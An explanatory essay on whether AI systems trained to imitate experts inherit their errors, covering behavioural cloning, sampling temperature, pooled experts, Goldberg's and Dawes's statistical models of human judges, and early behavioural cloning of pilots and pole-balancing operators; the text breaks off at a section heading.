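# Whether AI systems that imitate an expert inherit the expert's errors

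## What a copy of an expert can inherit

Developers can train an AI system to answer questions as a particular expert would. Suppose they train a language model (a program that learns from text to predict which words come next) on everything one physicist wrote, including her letters and lecture notes. A student then asks the model about a theory that the physicist rejected all her life but that experiments confirmed after her death. If the training worked, the model's answer will be that the theory is false, probably with the physicist's favourite objections, and it will be wrong because it imitates her accurately.

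The developers wanted the physicist's knowledge, and the training that captured it also captured her mistakes, without any malfunction in the system. A copy may repeat some of those mistakes, avoid others, and make a few of them more often than she did.

### How imitation learning works

Imitation learning means training a system to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines this formally. The expert usually supplies pairs (s, a), where s is a situation and a is the action the expert took in it. The learner is then trained to approximate the expert's policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a self-driving car, the situation might be a camera image and the action a turn of the wheel. For the physicist's copy, the situation is a question and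 the action is her answer.

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict recorded actions from recorded situations. Language models fit this description closely. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), imitation learning means applying the standard next-word training objective to examples of good behaviour. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens cloning to supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning is the natural way to copy one physicist, since nobody writes enough in a lifetime to teach a large model language from scratch. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) call imitation learning the dominant paradigm for understanding how language models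 train.

Training adjusts the system to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For behavioural cloning, the loss on each recorded example is −ln π(a|s), the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave to what the expert did. Say the physicist answered "no" when a colleague asked whether the theory was right. A copy that gave "no" a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.11. A copy that gave "no" only 10%, and put the other 90% on the correct answer, has a loss of about 2.30, some twenty times as much. The formula does not take into account whether the expert's answer was correct. *What is the Reward for Handwriting?* (2020) describes imitation learning as rewarding a model for how well it mimics the expert and not for direct knowledge of the task. *Imputer* (2020), a paper on speech recognition, says that a model that imitates a stand-in expert is limited by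 that expert's "knowledge (and errors)".

The same formula applies when the expert is inconsistent. If the expert gives a certain answer a fraction p of the time, and the copy assigns that answer probability q, the average loss is −p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q). This is smallest when q equals p. A copy with enough data and capacity therefore matches how often the expert gives each answer, including the wrong ones.

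In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more reward. When it is trained on outcomes, the reward depends on a result, such as a won game or a checked proof, and not on how closely the system resembles a person. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI needs far more of this kind of training, because an agent that learns to match expert answers may inherit the flawed assumptions behind them. For example, an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects, while one trained on answers from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to move from one way of thinking to the next, and an agent that only imitates experts doesn't run any.

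They add that training on a reward does not always avoid the problem. If an expert scores the system's proposals before seeing how they turn out, the system cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. Their argument is strongest for beliefs that everyone in an era shared. Where the experts of the time disagreed, or one expert wavered, the record contains more than one answer, and the outcome depends on how the copy chooses among them.

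### Four kinds of imperfection

A random error varies from one occasion to the next. The physicist drops a minus sign because she is tired, and the next morning she does the same calculation correctly. A consistent error, or bias, goes in the same direction every time the situation recurs. For example, she might always underestimate the friction in a certain kind of apparatus. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) warns that agents which learn from human supervision will "inevitably" reproduce human biases, a word that fits consistent errors much better than random ones.

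Whether a copy inherits an error depends partly on what the record contains. A radiologist might, for example, miss more tumours late in a shift. Her lapses look like random noise if the scans don't record the time of day, but if they do, a copy can learn to miss tumours on scans stamped late in the evening, even though it doesn't get tired.

A copy can also inherit an expert's poor calibration, which is a mismatch between how confident she sounds and how often she is right. If the physicist calls a hundred claims certain and only seventy are true, she is overconfident, and a copy that has learned when she writes "certainly" will be overconfident in the same cases. The copy's internal probabilities do not correct this, because they estimate what she would say rather than what is true. If the copy gives "no" a probability of 90%, that may be an accurate estimate of how often she would say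 no, even if "no" is true much less often.

Resistance to a new idea is a fault in how a person's beliefs change, so no single answer can reveal it. Eminent scientists have rejected theories that proved correct. Two physicists might reject such a theory in the same year and for the same reasons, but one accepts it after the decisive experiment, while the other explains the experiment away for the rest of his career. Copies trained on what each had written up to the year they rejected the theory could be nearly identical.

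It is also unclear what it would mean for a copy to change its mind. Continual learning is the ability of a system to keep improving throughout its existence, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that most current AI systems lack it. A language model ordinarily doesn't remember what somebody explained to it in an earlier conversation. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that imitation cannot supply this ability. A model's weights (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned) stay fixed once training ends, whereas a person's brain keeps changing over years of study. On his account, a language model can imitate "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but it cannot imitate the learning in between, at least not well enough to extend it to years spent building an unfamiliar field.

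One commenter on the post objected that a model can write notes to itself as it works and build on them. Byrnes replied that notes about concepts missing from the weights would be as unintelligible to the model as the textbook that prompted them. He proposed training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it a linear algebra textbook and seeing whether it can make further progress. He predicts that the model would fail, but acknowledges that nobody has tried this.

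Whether the physicist's copy can assess a new theory depends largely on how foreign the theory is to her. If the theory uses concepts she already had, a questioner can include the new evidence in the question, and the copy can weigh it without retraining. But the copy may still resist the theory, because its training data includes her published replies to ideas that were new to her, and it can learn from them to object to anything new. It would then have her habit of resistance without whatever might eventually have changed her mind.

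### Temperature

A copy that has learned the expert's frequencies still has to produce an answer, and a setting called temperature decides how strongly it favours the likeliest one. If the copy gives an answer probability p, then at temperature T it produces that answer with probability

p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all possible answers).

At T = 1 the formula changes nothing. Below 1, it favours answers that were already likely, and near 0 the copy always gives the most likely answer.

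Suppose the expert answers a question with two possible answers correctly 7 times in 10. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the copy is right with probability 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If the expert is right only 3 times in 10, the copy is right about 16% of the time.

| The expert is right | Copy at T = 1 | Copy at T = 0.5 | Copy near T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times in 10 | 70% | about 84% | always |
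| 3 times in 10 | 30% | about 16% | never |

So the same setting removes occasional errors and makes the copy repeat habitual ones every time. The effect on the total score depends on the mix of questions. On an exam with 80 easier questions and 20 harder ones, the expert averages 62. Her copy averages about 71 at T = 0.5 and scores 80 near T = 0, where it gets all 20 harder questions wrong. Researchers call it transcendence when a copy scores higher than every expert whose data trained it. On an exam with 20 easier questions and 80 harder ones, the expert averages 38 and the copy scores 20 near T = 0.

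For a lower temperature T to help, the correct answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one, even if the expert gives it less than half the time. If an expert is right 4 times in 10 and spreads her mistakes evenly over three different wrong answers, the copy is right about 57% of the time at T = 0.5 and almost always when T is close to 0. If she gave the same wrong answer every time she made a mistake, the copy would almost always be wrong when T is close to 0.

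Some methods for cleaning up an expert's data have the same effect. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe one that first trains an ordinary copy, then trains a second in which each recorded action is weighted by the probability the first copy gave it. Rare actions count for little, on the assumption that they are probably noise. In the idealised two-answer case, this squares the expert's frequencies before rescaling them, just as T = 0.5 does, and a further round cubes them. The method suits an expert who is usually right and sometimes careless, but on the 3-in-10 question it makes the copy more likely to repeat the expert's mistake.

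These figures are idealised in two respects. First, a real archive seldom holds ten answers to one question. The survey distinguishes a "hard label", which records only that a driver turned right, from a "soft label", which would record an 80% chance of turning right and a 20% chance of turning left. Imitation learning normally supplies hard labels, so the copy has to use the expert's answers to similar questions to estimate how likely she was to give each answer, and the estimate may be wrong. Second, a language model applies temperature to each successive word or piece of a word, not to whole answers, so the percentages for a long reply will differ.

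### One person, a pool of experts, a persona

A copy can also be trained on a pool of experts, meaning many people whose recorded behaviour goes into one training set. Pooling can turn one expert's consistent error into a minority answer, which a low temperature can remove. Suppose three physicists each always get one question wrong, a different question for each, and answer the other two correctly. A copy of any one of them repeats her error at every temperature. In the pooled record, though, each question has two correct answers for every wrong one, so a copy of the pool is right two times in three at T = 1, four times in five at T = 0.5, and almost always near T = 0. Pooling does not correct an error that all three physicists share.

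This works only if the model does not tell the experts apart. If prose style or a signature identifies the writer, a model can learn each physicist's habits separately and reproduce whichever set fits the question.

Language models make use of this when they adopt a persona, the real or invented character that a model speaks as. A user may ask a general-purpose model to reply as the physicist, with no further training. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, treats such prompting as behavioural cloning on a larger scale, where the expert is everything in the training text that resembles a demonstration. The physicist's own papers may then be a small part of what shapes the persona. Biographies, textbook anecdotes and jokes about her stubbornness also contribute, and may make the persona more stubborn than she was. The persona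 may also draw on experiments done after her death. An invented persona, such as "a brilliant physicist", has no track record, so there is no original error rate to compare with the model's.

### Errors that the copying adds

A copy can make mistakes that the expert did not, and one reason is that it lacks information the expert had. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of hand gestures at an intersection, which a human driver understands but a self-driving car may not recognise. The driver correctly stops or goes according to the gesture. In the car's records, the driver sometimes stops and sometimes goes at intersections that look the same, so a copy learns to stop or go at random, in similar proportions, and is sometimes wrong. Lowering the temperature only makes the car choose the more common action more often, whatever the gesture.

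A better-informed teacher can be a worse one to imitate, an effect that *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* calls the imitation gap. For example, a guide who knows where the exit is walks straight to it. Someone who doesn't know where it is needs to learn to search, but copying the guide gives them no examples of searching.

Calibration can suffer for a similar reason. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* attributes the problem to a human demonstrator who may know more than the model. Suppose the physicist correctly states the mass of a particle from memory, without hedging. A copy that never learned the figure can still learn that she answers such questions with a precise number and no hedge, and it will produce a number without the knowledge that justified her confidence.

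Small departures from the expert also accumulate when one action leads to the next. The expert's records cover the situations the expert got into. A copy that strays a little ends up in situations the records cover poorly, where it is likely to stray further. If a copy had a 1% chance of departing from the expert at each step and could not recover, about 37% of runs would still be following the expert after 100 steps. This problem affects long chains of reasoning, though a single answer largely avoids it.

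To tell whether a copy inherited an error from the expert or added it, an investigator needs to know what the expert would have said given the same information. While she is alive, the investigator can ask her, preferably more than once, because a single reply doesn't show whether an error is a slip or a habit. After her death, the investigator can keep some of her writings out of the training data and compare the copy's answers with them. This works only for questions she addressed, so it can't be used to check the copy's answers about a theory published after she died.

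## Statistical models of human judges, from the 1950s

Psychologists were copying experts with equations long before language models existed. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces the idea to Henry Wallace, later US vice president, who in 1923 suggested using weighted sums to analyse how people judged corn. Interest grew after 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as students' performance better than trained professionals did.

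Meehl's formulas came from data on outcomes, which many professionals don't have. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, but only occasionally learns what happened. Goldberg wanted to know whether a statistical model could improve on her ratings using only the ratings themselves.

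### Fitting an equation to a judge

In this research a "judge" is anyone who makes predictions from a set of facts. An investigator describes each case by the same list of numbers, called cues: for a caller, these might include age, the number of past attempts and whether a weapon is available. The judge rates a few dozen or a few hundred cases. The investigator then fits a linear regression, which finds the weights b that bring the sum

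b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

as close as possible to the judge's ratings, where each x is a cue. The true outcomes play no part in the calculation. This is behavioural cloning with a very simple learner, and the researchers call it "bootstrapping" when they let the equation replace the judge.

The equation can beat the judge because people are inconsistent. Suppose the psychologist rates a caller 6 out of 10 on a good morning, but would have rated the same caller 4 after a bad night. Her sleep isn't among the cues, so over many cases its effects largely cancel out and the weights describe how she usually responds. The finished equation gives the same answer to the same cues every time. (A low temperature also removes inconsistency, though it does so by picking the likeliest answer instead of averaging.)

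In the standard theory of psychological tests, removing all of a judge's random errors raises her accuracy from r to r ÷ √(reliability), provided those errors are unrelated to the outcome. Here r is the correlation between her ratings and the outcome, and reliability is the correlation between two sets of ratings she gives to the same cases. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one, and is negative when one rises as the other falls. Goldberg supposes that the psychologist's ratings correlate .40 with what callers go on to do, and asks whether anything could raise that to .50. Removing her random errors would be enough if her reliability were .64, but would gain nothing if she were already perfectly consistent.

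Asking judges how much weight they give each fact works less well than inferring the weights from their decisions. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study at Bowling Green State University in which 42 faculty members assigned salaries to profiles of their colleagues. Forty of them also stated their weights. For all 40, an equation fitted to their decisions predicted further decisions better than their stated weights did. A model fitted to an expert's decisions can therefore inherit a bias that the expert does not know about.

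### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens: a judge can't see the outcome directly, only cues that are related to it. Later researchers turned this picture into an equation by fitting two regressions to the same cues. One predicts the judge's ratings and the other predicts the true outcomes. The judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between her ratings and the outcomes, is then

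accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²).

The four terms are all correlations:

- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the regression that predicts them. It is high when a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome well.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the regression fitted to them. It is usually called her consistency.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as she should.
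- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge knows something useful that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

Replacing the judge with her own regression makes Rs equal to 1, because the regression predicts itself perfectly. The second half of the equation becomes zero, so the copy's accuracy is G·Re. The copy removes her inconsistency but keeps any mistakes in her weights, which lower G.

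Suppose only one of two unrelated cues matters, but the judge gives them equal weight. G is then about .71. If Re and Rs are both .80 and C is zero, the judge's accuracy is .71 × .80 × .80, or about .45. The copy's accuracy is about .57, but an equation with the right weights would reach .80. Collecting more of her ratings would not close that gap, because it would only give a more precise estimate of her mistaken weights.

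Subtracting the judge's accuracy from the copy's gives Goldberg's formula for the gain:

gain = G·Re·(1−Rs) − C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²).

A linear copy of a judge benefits from being consistent but loses any of the judge's knowledge that a weighted sum can't express. For example, an experienced psychologist might worry about a high score on one scale only when another scale is also high. A linear regression can't represent that rule, so it treats the rule's effects as inconsistency. The copy therefore loses useful knowledge if the rule is sound, or a consistent error if the rule is unfounded. It inherits only the consistent errors that a weighted sum can reproduce.

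The equation also leaves out one common kind of bias because, as Doherty and colleagues point out, correlations ignore differences in averages. If a psychologist overestimates every caller's risk by 20 percentage points, her correlation with the outcomes doesn't change, and neither does her copy's. But the constant b₀ in the regression reproduces the overestimate in full, so a copy can correlate better with the outcomes than the expert does and still be just as badly calibrated.

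### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

To test the method, Goldberg needed a task with known answers. He used data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from hospitals and clinics across the United States. Each patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Hospital staff had diagnosed each patient as either psychotic, meaning out of touch with reality, or neurotic, meaning distressed but still in touch with it. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every patient's profile of scores on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

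Goldberg found that the typical copy was slightly more accurate than the typical psychologist, with a correlation of .31 against .28. Of the 29 copies, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated, and none of the other four was meaningfully less accurate. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the pattern across the scores mattered more than the individual scores. If they were right, a weighted sum should have done badly.

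He also checked that the copies weren't just fitting quirks of the profiles used to build them. When he built each copy from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the copies still won 72% of the comparisons.

Goldberg's averages for all 861 patients show where the gain came from. The right-hand column is for a "composite judge", which he made by averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient.

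| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| G (match of weights) | .68 | .72 |
| Re (predictability of the diagnosis) | .46 | .46 |
| Rs (consistency) | .77 | .89 |
| C (knowledge outside the weighted sum) | .08 | .13 |
| Accuracy of the judge | .28 | .35 |
| Accuracy of the copy | .31 | .33 |

For the typical psychologist, the first half of the equation is .68 × .46 × .77, or about .24. The second half is .08 × .89 × .64, or about .05. Their sum is about .29, which matches the measured accuracy of .28 apart from rounding. The copy's accuracy is .68 × .46, or .31. It gained about .07 from perfect consistency and lost nearly .05 by leaving out the knowledge outside the weighted sum.

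The typical copy was still much less accurate than the questionnaire allowed. The best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores correlated .46 with the diagnosis, and a crude formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached .44. The psychologists' mistaken weights therefore lowered the typical copy's correlation by about .15, about five times the gain from copying. Bad judges also produced bad copies. The least accurate psychologist had a correlation of .14, and the least accurate copy had one of .16.

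### Why averaging left nothing for the copy to add

The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings was more accurate than the typical copy, at .35, but an equation fitted to that average was less accurate, at .33. Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency that fitting an equation removes. Errors caused by one psychologist's tiredness or another's distraction tended to cancel, and consistency rose from .77 to .89. Making the average perfectly consistent could have raised its accuracy by only about .04.

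Averaging the psychologists' judgments also raised C from .08 to .13, which suggests that they shared some real knowledge about patterns in the scores, and that this knowledge was easier to detect once their individual errors had cancelled. Fitting a weighted sum discarded this knowledge, which lowered accuracy by about .05.

Averaging improved the weights too, but only from .68 to .72. The gain would probably have been much larger if the 29 psychologists had made unrelated mistakes, which suggests that many of their mistakes were shared. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about the value of some piece of information, an equation that simulates them will reproduce those misconceptions.

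A copy of the best psychologist would presumably be better than a copy of the group, but without outcomes it's hard to know who the best psychologist is. Goldberg found that consistency had no relationship to accuracy, and agreement with the group wasn't a reliable guide either. Copies of psychologists who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group's copy, while copies of the dissenters did either much better or much worse. Anyone who wants a copy to avoid an error that most experts share therefore has to choose a dissenter to copy without knowing which dissenters are right.

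### When the gain appears

Goldberg's gain of .03 is small, and his task was unusually hard to predict. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled results from 259 task environments in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The average accuracy was .55 for the judges and .64 for their copies. G, Re and Rs each averaged close to .80, so the judges lost about as much accuracy to inconsistency as to mistaken weights.

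The copies' figure is an estimate, G·Re, and Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only new cases can properly test a copy. About four fifths of the environments were laboratory tasks, often with just two or three cues. Many laboratory papers didn't report C, so Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. This favours the copy because it implies that the judge had no extra knowledge for the copy to lose.

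They found that copying helps most when the outcome is predictable and the judge is inconsistent, as the equation implies. It also helps more when the investigator gives the judge the cues than when the judge has to find or assess them herself. Copies of inexperienced judges gained more than copies of experts. After allowing for differences between tasks, experts were more consistent than novices, but their weights were no better. If that is generally true, much of what distinguished the experts was consistency, which a copy of a novice has automatically.

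*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only tasks that resembled real decisions and excludes any in which judges learned from feedback. Across 52 tasks, the copy's average gain over the judge was .07, and the copy was more accurate than the judge in 42 of them. The gain averaged .12 for novices but only .03 for experts, with a confidence interval for experts from −.07 to .10. Kaufmann and Wittmann do not regard this as clear evidence that expertise makes a difference, but the case for copying experts is weaker than the overall average suggests.

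*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) put meteorologists' average consistency at .95 across five tasks. Kaufmann and Wittmann later found no gain in accuracy from copying these already consistent experts. In some other tasks, copying reduced accuracy. When clinicians estimated people's IQs from their responses to inkblots, their copies were less accurate than the clinicians themselves by .14 and .17. If the judge's weights are at all useful, the equation allows such a loss only when C is positive, so the clinicians must have been using something that the weighted sum missed.

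The 2013 analysis reports a much larger gain of .23 after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. But that figure is the copies' corrected accuracy, .62, minus the judges' uncorrected accuracy, .39. Using the judges' corrected accuracy, .45, reduces the gain to .17. Even this smaller gain is an estimate of what might happen with error-free measurements, which hospitals don't have.

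### Dawes and the random weights

In a talk published as *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), Robyn Dawes quoted his own 1971 explanation of why a copy can beat the expert and added, "I was wrong." He had argued that the copy distills the expert's knowledge and leaves out the human failings.

Dawes had realised that nobody had compared the copies with equations whose weights didn't come from the judge. So he had a research assistant generate 10,000 equations with random weights for each of several tasks. The only constraint was that each cue count in the right direction, so better grades, for example, always raised a student's predicted performance. He also tried giving all the cues equal weight. The table shows the correlation of each method's predictions with the true outcomes.

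| Task | Judge | Copy of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

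The copies beat the judges in all five tasks, but the random equations did about as well as the copies overall. The random equations were slightly behind the copies in the first task, further behind in the last, and ahead in the other three. Equal weights beat the copies in every task. Weights fitted to outcomes did worse than equal weights in three tasks, which Dawes attributes to having too few cases to estimate the weights reliably.

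Random weights do so well because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar answers. If two cues are unrelated, a sum that counts the first twice as heavily as the second still correlates .80 with one that does the reverse. The correlation is even higher when the cues are positively related, as grades and test scores usually are. In many tasks, therefore, inherited mistakes in the size of the weights reduce accuracy fairly little. A copy's success is also poor evidence that it has captured an expert's subtler judgment, since almost any weights with the right signs would have succeeded too.

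The mistakes can still reduce accuracy substantially, though. In the fourth task, a copy of the Oregon admissions committee scored .25, about half of what equal weights achieved. That suggests the committee weighed applicants in a way that made its predictions worse, and that the copy did the same. The judge's figure in that row comes from only 23 students, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

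The random equations also relied on human expertise, because somebody had to decide which facts to record and in which direction each one counted. Dawes concluded that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. His best example is Hillel Einhorn's study of patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when Einhorn put them into a regression.

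A copy of those doctors' overall ratings would have been useless, and in Kaufmann and Wittmann's analysis of the study, the copies did no better than the doctors. The doctors noticed things in the biopsies that mattered but combined them badly, and a system that learns from their overall ratings learns the bad combination. Making use of what they had noticed required knowing the patients' survival times.

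Dawes reported one published case in which copying appeared to fail. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 companies would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and their copies 72%. Some of the ratios had a few extreme values, which can distort a regression. When Goldberg rescaled those ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the copies beat the officers they were based on. Libby's copies had apparently made errors that the officers had not. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone without copying any officer, classified 80% of the companies correctly.

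### From weighted sums to machine learning

Modern machine-learning systems can represent patterns and exceptions that a linear regression misses. They can therefore reproduce useful expert knowledge that Goldberg's equations lost, but also mistaken rules that a linear regression would have left out.

Bail hearings produce many recorded decisions. A judge decides whether a defendant should go home or to jail before trial, largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released. Mullainathan describes two faults in these decisions. The same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day, and judges make systematic errors, releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. A model that imitates a judge would remove much of the inconsistency but could keep the systematic errors.

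In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; journal version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained one algorithm to predict how defendants would behave and another to predict what judges would decide. The second, much like Goldberg's model, was built from the judges' own decisions, and the researchers used it to study how the judges were going wrong. They concluded that a key problem seems to be that judges respond to "noise" as if it were a meaningful signal. As with the radiologist's late-shift lapses, a model that imitates the judges can learn this mistake only if the file records what they were reacting to.

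Training on defendants' behaviour avoids imitating judges directly, but their decisions still shape the data. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released, so the outcomes come only from defendants the judges released. Judges may also care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge who disagrees with the algorithm may be mistaken, or she may have different priorities or know something that isn't in the file.

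A report by the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) takes up this problem using the same New York City data. Its method, which Ashesh Rambachan developed, assumes that each judge pursues her own goals and accurately predicts who will fail to appear in court, using the recorded facts and some information that only she can see. If her decisions are inconsistent with those assumptions, the researchers conclude that she makes systematic prediction mistakes. This test requires stronger evidence of error than a comparison with an algorithm does, because it allows for her own goals and private information. It would be sensible to run it on experts before copying them, since averaging won't remove systematic mistakes.

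In medicine, even data that look like outcomes can contain doctors' errors. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) argues that health records measure patients' characteristics and illnesses imperfectly, and that algorithms trained on them can "reproduce and even magnify existing errors". If doctors seldom test younger women for heart disease, for example, the records will contain few diagnoses of it in younger women, and an algorithm trained to predict diagnoses will rate their risk as low. If doctors rely on that rating when deciding whom to test, they will test even fewer of these women, and the next records will be even more misleading. The algorithm has partly been trained to imitate the doctors, though its developers may believe they trained it on the truth. Goldberg's study has a mild form of this problem, because its "true" answers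 were other clinicians' diagnoses.

Doctors normally grade the damage they can see on a knee X-ray, and a system trained on those grades learns to detect what the doctors detect. Pierson and colleagues (2021) instead trained a system to predict how much pain patients reported, and it found causes of pain in the X-rays that the doctors' grades had missed. Patients' reports have their own errors, since people describe the same pain differently. But those errors don't depend on what doctors have learned to look for in an X-ray, so the system could find something the doctors had overlooked.

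## Machines trained on skilled operators, from the 1980s

Goldberg's psychologists judged one patient at a time, and a wrong rating had no effect on the next patient. But each action a pilot or crane operator takes changes the situation they face a moment later. When computer scientists began training machines to imitate such operators, they found that a machine could be steadier than the person who trained it, but could also fail completely in situations that person would have handled.

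An early example is ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained to steer a vehicle in the late 1980s. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie (1990) trained a machine to copy people balancing a pole on a moving cart. Suc and Bratko (1999) credit Donald Michie with the term "behavioural cloning", though they think a researcher named Donaldson had probably tried the idea by 1964.

### Skills that operators could not explain

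One reason to copy operators from recordings is that operators can't describe what they do. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko recalls an experiment he ran with Tanja Urbančič (1994) in which crane operators wrote instructions for a novice or a computer program, but no program based on those instructions worked.

Bratko then had eight students learn to balance a simulated pole on a cart. They saw only four moving bars on a screen, without knowing what the bars stood for, and could push left or right with a fixed force. Two students who had managed the task at least once spent about a week trying to write their method as a program. Their best program brought the cart to the middle of the track and then let the pole fall. One of them, Andrej Zalar, later recorded two careful demonstrations and gave them to a learning program, which produced several working controllers.

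But the controller that Bratko examined balanced the pole differently from Zalar. Zalar usually kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps, while the controller reversed direction almost as often as the simulator allowed, about five times as often as he did. A copy's success is poor evidence that it has learned the expert's method, as Dawes's random weights had already suggested.

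### The clean-up effect

The best-known early experiment used a flight simulator. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes how Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie (1992) recorded three people who each flew the same route 30 times. The route had seven stages, from take-off to landing, and the recordings contained about 90,000 events. The researchers built a separate autopilot for each person because people fly differently. One pilot might hold a steady altitude with the throttle, and another by tilting the nose up and down.

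A program called C4.5 turned the recordings into decision trees, which choose an action through a series of tests on the situation. Each stage of the flight had four trees, one for each control. One pilot's take-off tree pulled the stick back hard once the plane was moving, until the nose reached an elevation of 4, and then levelled the stick. Because the researchers had built in a delay to match human reaction time, the nose usually kept rising to about 11, close to what the pilot typically reached.

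The finished autopilot flew very smoothly. Michie and his colleagues had seen the same thing in the pole-balancing task, where the copy performed more smoothly than its trainer, and called it the "clean-up effect". Bain and Sammut attribute it to pruning, which removes branches of a decision tree that rest on too little data or don't make the tree more accurate.

Suppose that in 100 similar moments a pilot holds the stick level 95 times and jerks it left 5 times through inattention. An unpruned tree may contain a rule based on some accidental difference between the five jerks and the rest, such as the amount of fuel left. Pruning merges the two groups, so the tree gives the more common action and holds the stick level. This resembles setting the temperature near zero, and it removes inconsistency much as Goldberg's equations did. But if the pilot banked too steeply in 95 of the 100 moments,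 the pruned tree would bank too steeply every time.

Pruning may not be the only reason the autopilot flew smoothly. The researchers also averaged each control's recent settings before passing them to the simulator, to prevent sudden movements. They chose how much to prune by testing the autopilot in the simulator and pruning further until it could no longer control the plane. Their method therefore used information about which versions of the autopilot could fly the plane, which a recording of the pilot doesn't contain.

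Pruning can also remove part of the skill. Bratko made a second version of Zalar's demonstrations that contained only simple facts, such as which way the pole was leaning and which way Zalar had last pushed. After heavy pruning, the tree no longer used the cart's position or speed, even though the task was to bring the cart to the middle. Bratko suggests that an operator may steer the cart by slightly varying when he reverses the push. Those variations were too irregular for the learning program to distinguish from noise. Pruning can remove an expert's rare adjustments for the same reason it can remove rare mistakes, and a program with only the recordings has no direct way to distinguish the two.

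### Brittle copies

Bratko's review covers work on pole balancing, aircraft, cranes and a machining process. It reports that researchers made successful copies in all four areas but saw the clean-up effect only "occasionally". The same data could produce a good copy or a bad one, depending on how the researchers set up the learning program. Even a good copy often failed when the task changed slightly.

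Bain and Sammut report that a copy could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data. A smooth flight along the practised route therefore showed only that the copy could handle situations like those in the recordings.

Bain and Sammut trace the problem to the form of the rules, which link situations directly to actions without representing what the actions are for. A pilot who knows that the plane should be lined up with the runway can work out what to do from an unfamiliar angle. Adding random disturbances during training helped somewhat, because the recordings then included more recoveries.

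Another remedy was to learn the expert's goals separately from the effects of the controls. Bain and Sammut's system, GRAIL, learned one set of rules for what the pilot was trying to achieve, such as a certain nose angle at a certain height, and another for how to achieve it. Its take-off rules took 65 lines of code instead of 221. It approached the runway reasonably well but, unlike the older copies, could not yet land the plane, and the researchers had not yet confirmed that it was less brittle. Suc and Bratko took a similar approach in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, learning the operator's path separately from the machine's behaviour, and reported that it usually worked better than direct copying.

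A system that copies an operator's goals need not inherit the operator's clumsy movements, since it works out its own way to reach each goal. It would still inherit a mistaken goal, such as approaching the runway too steeply.

### How small errors compound

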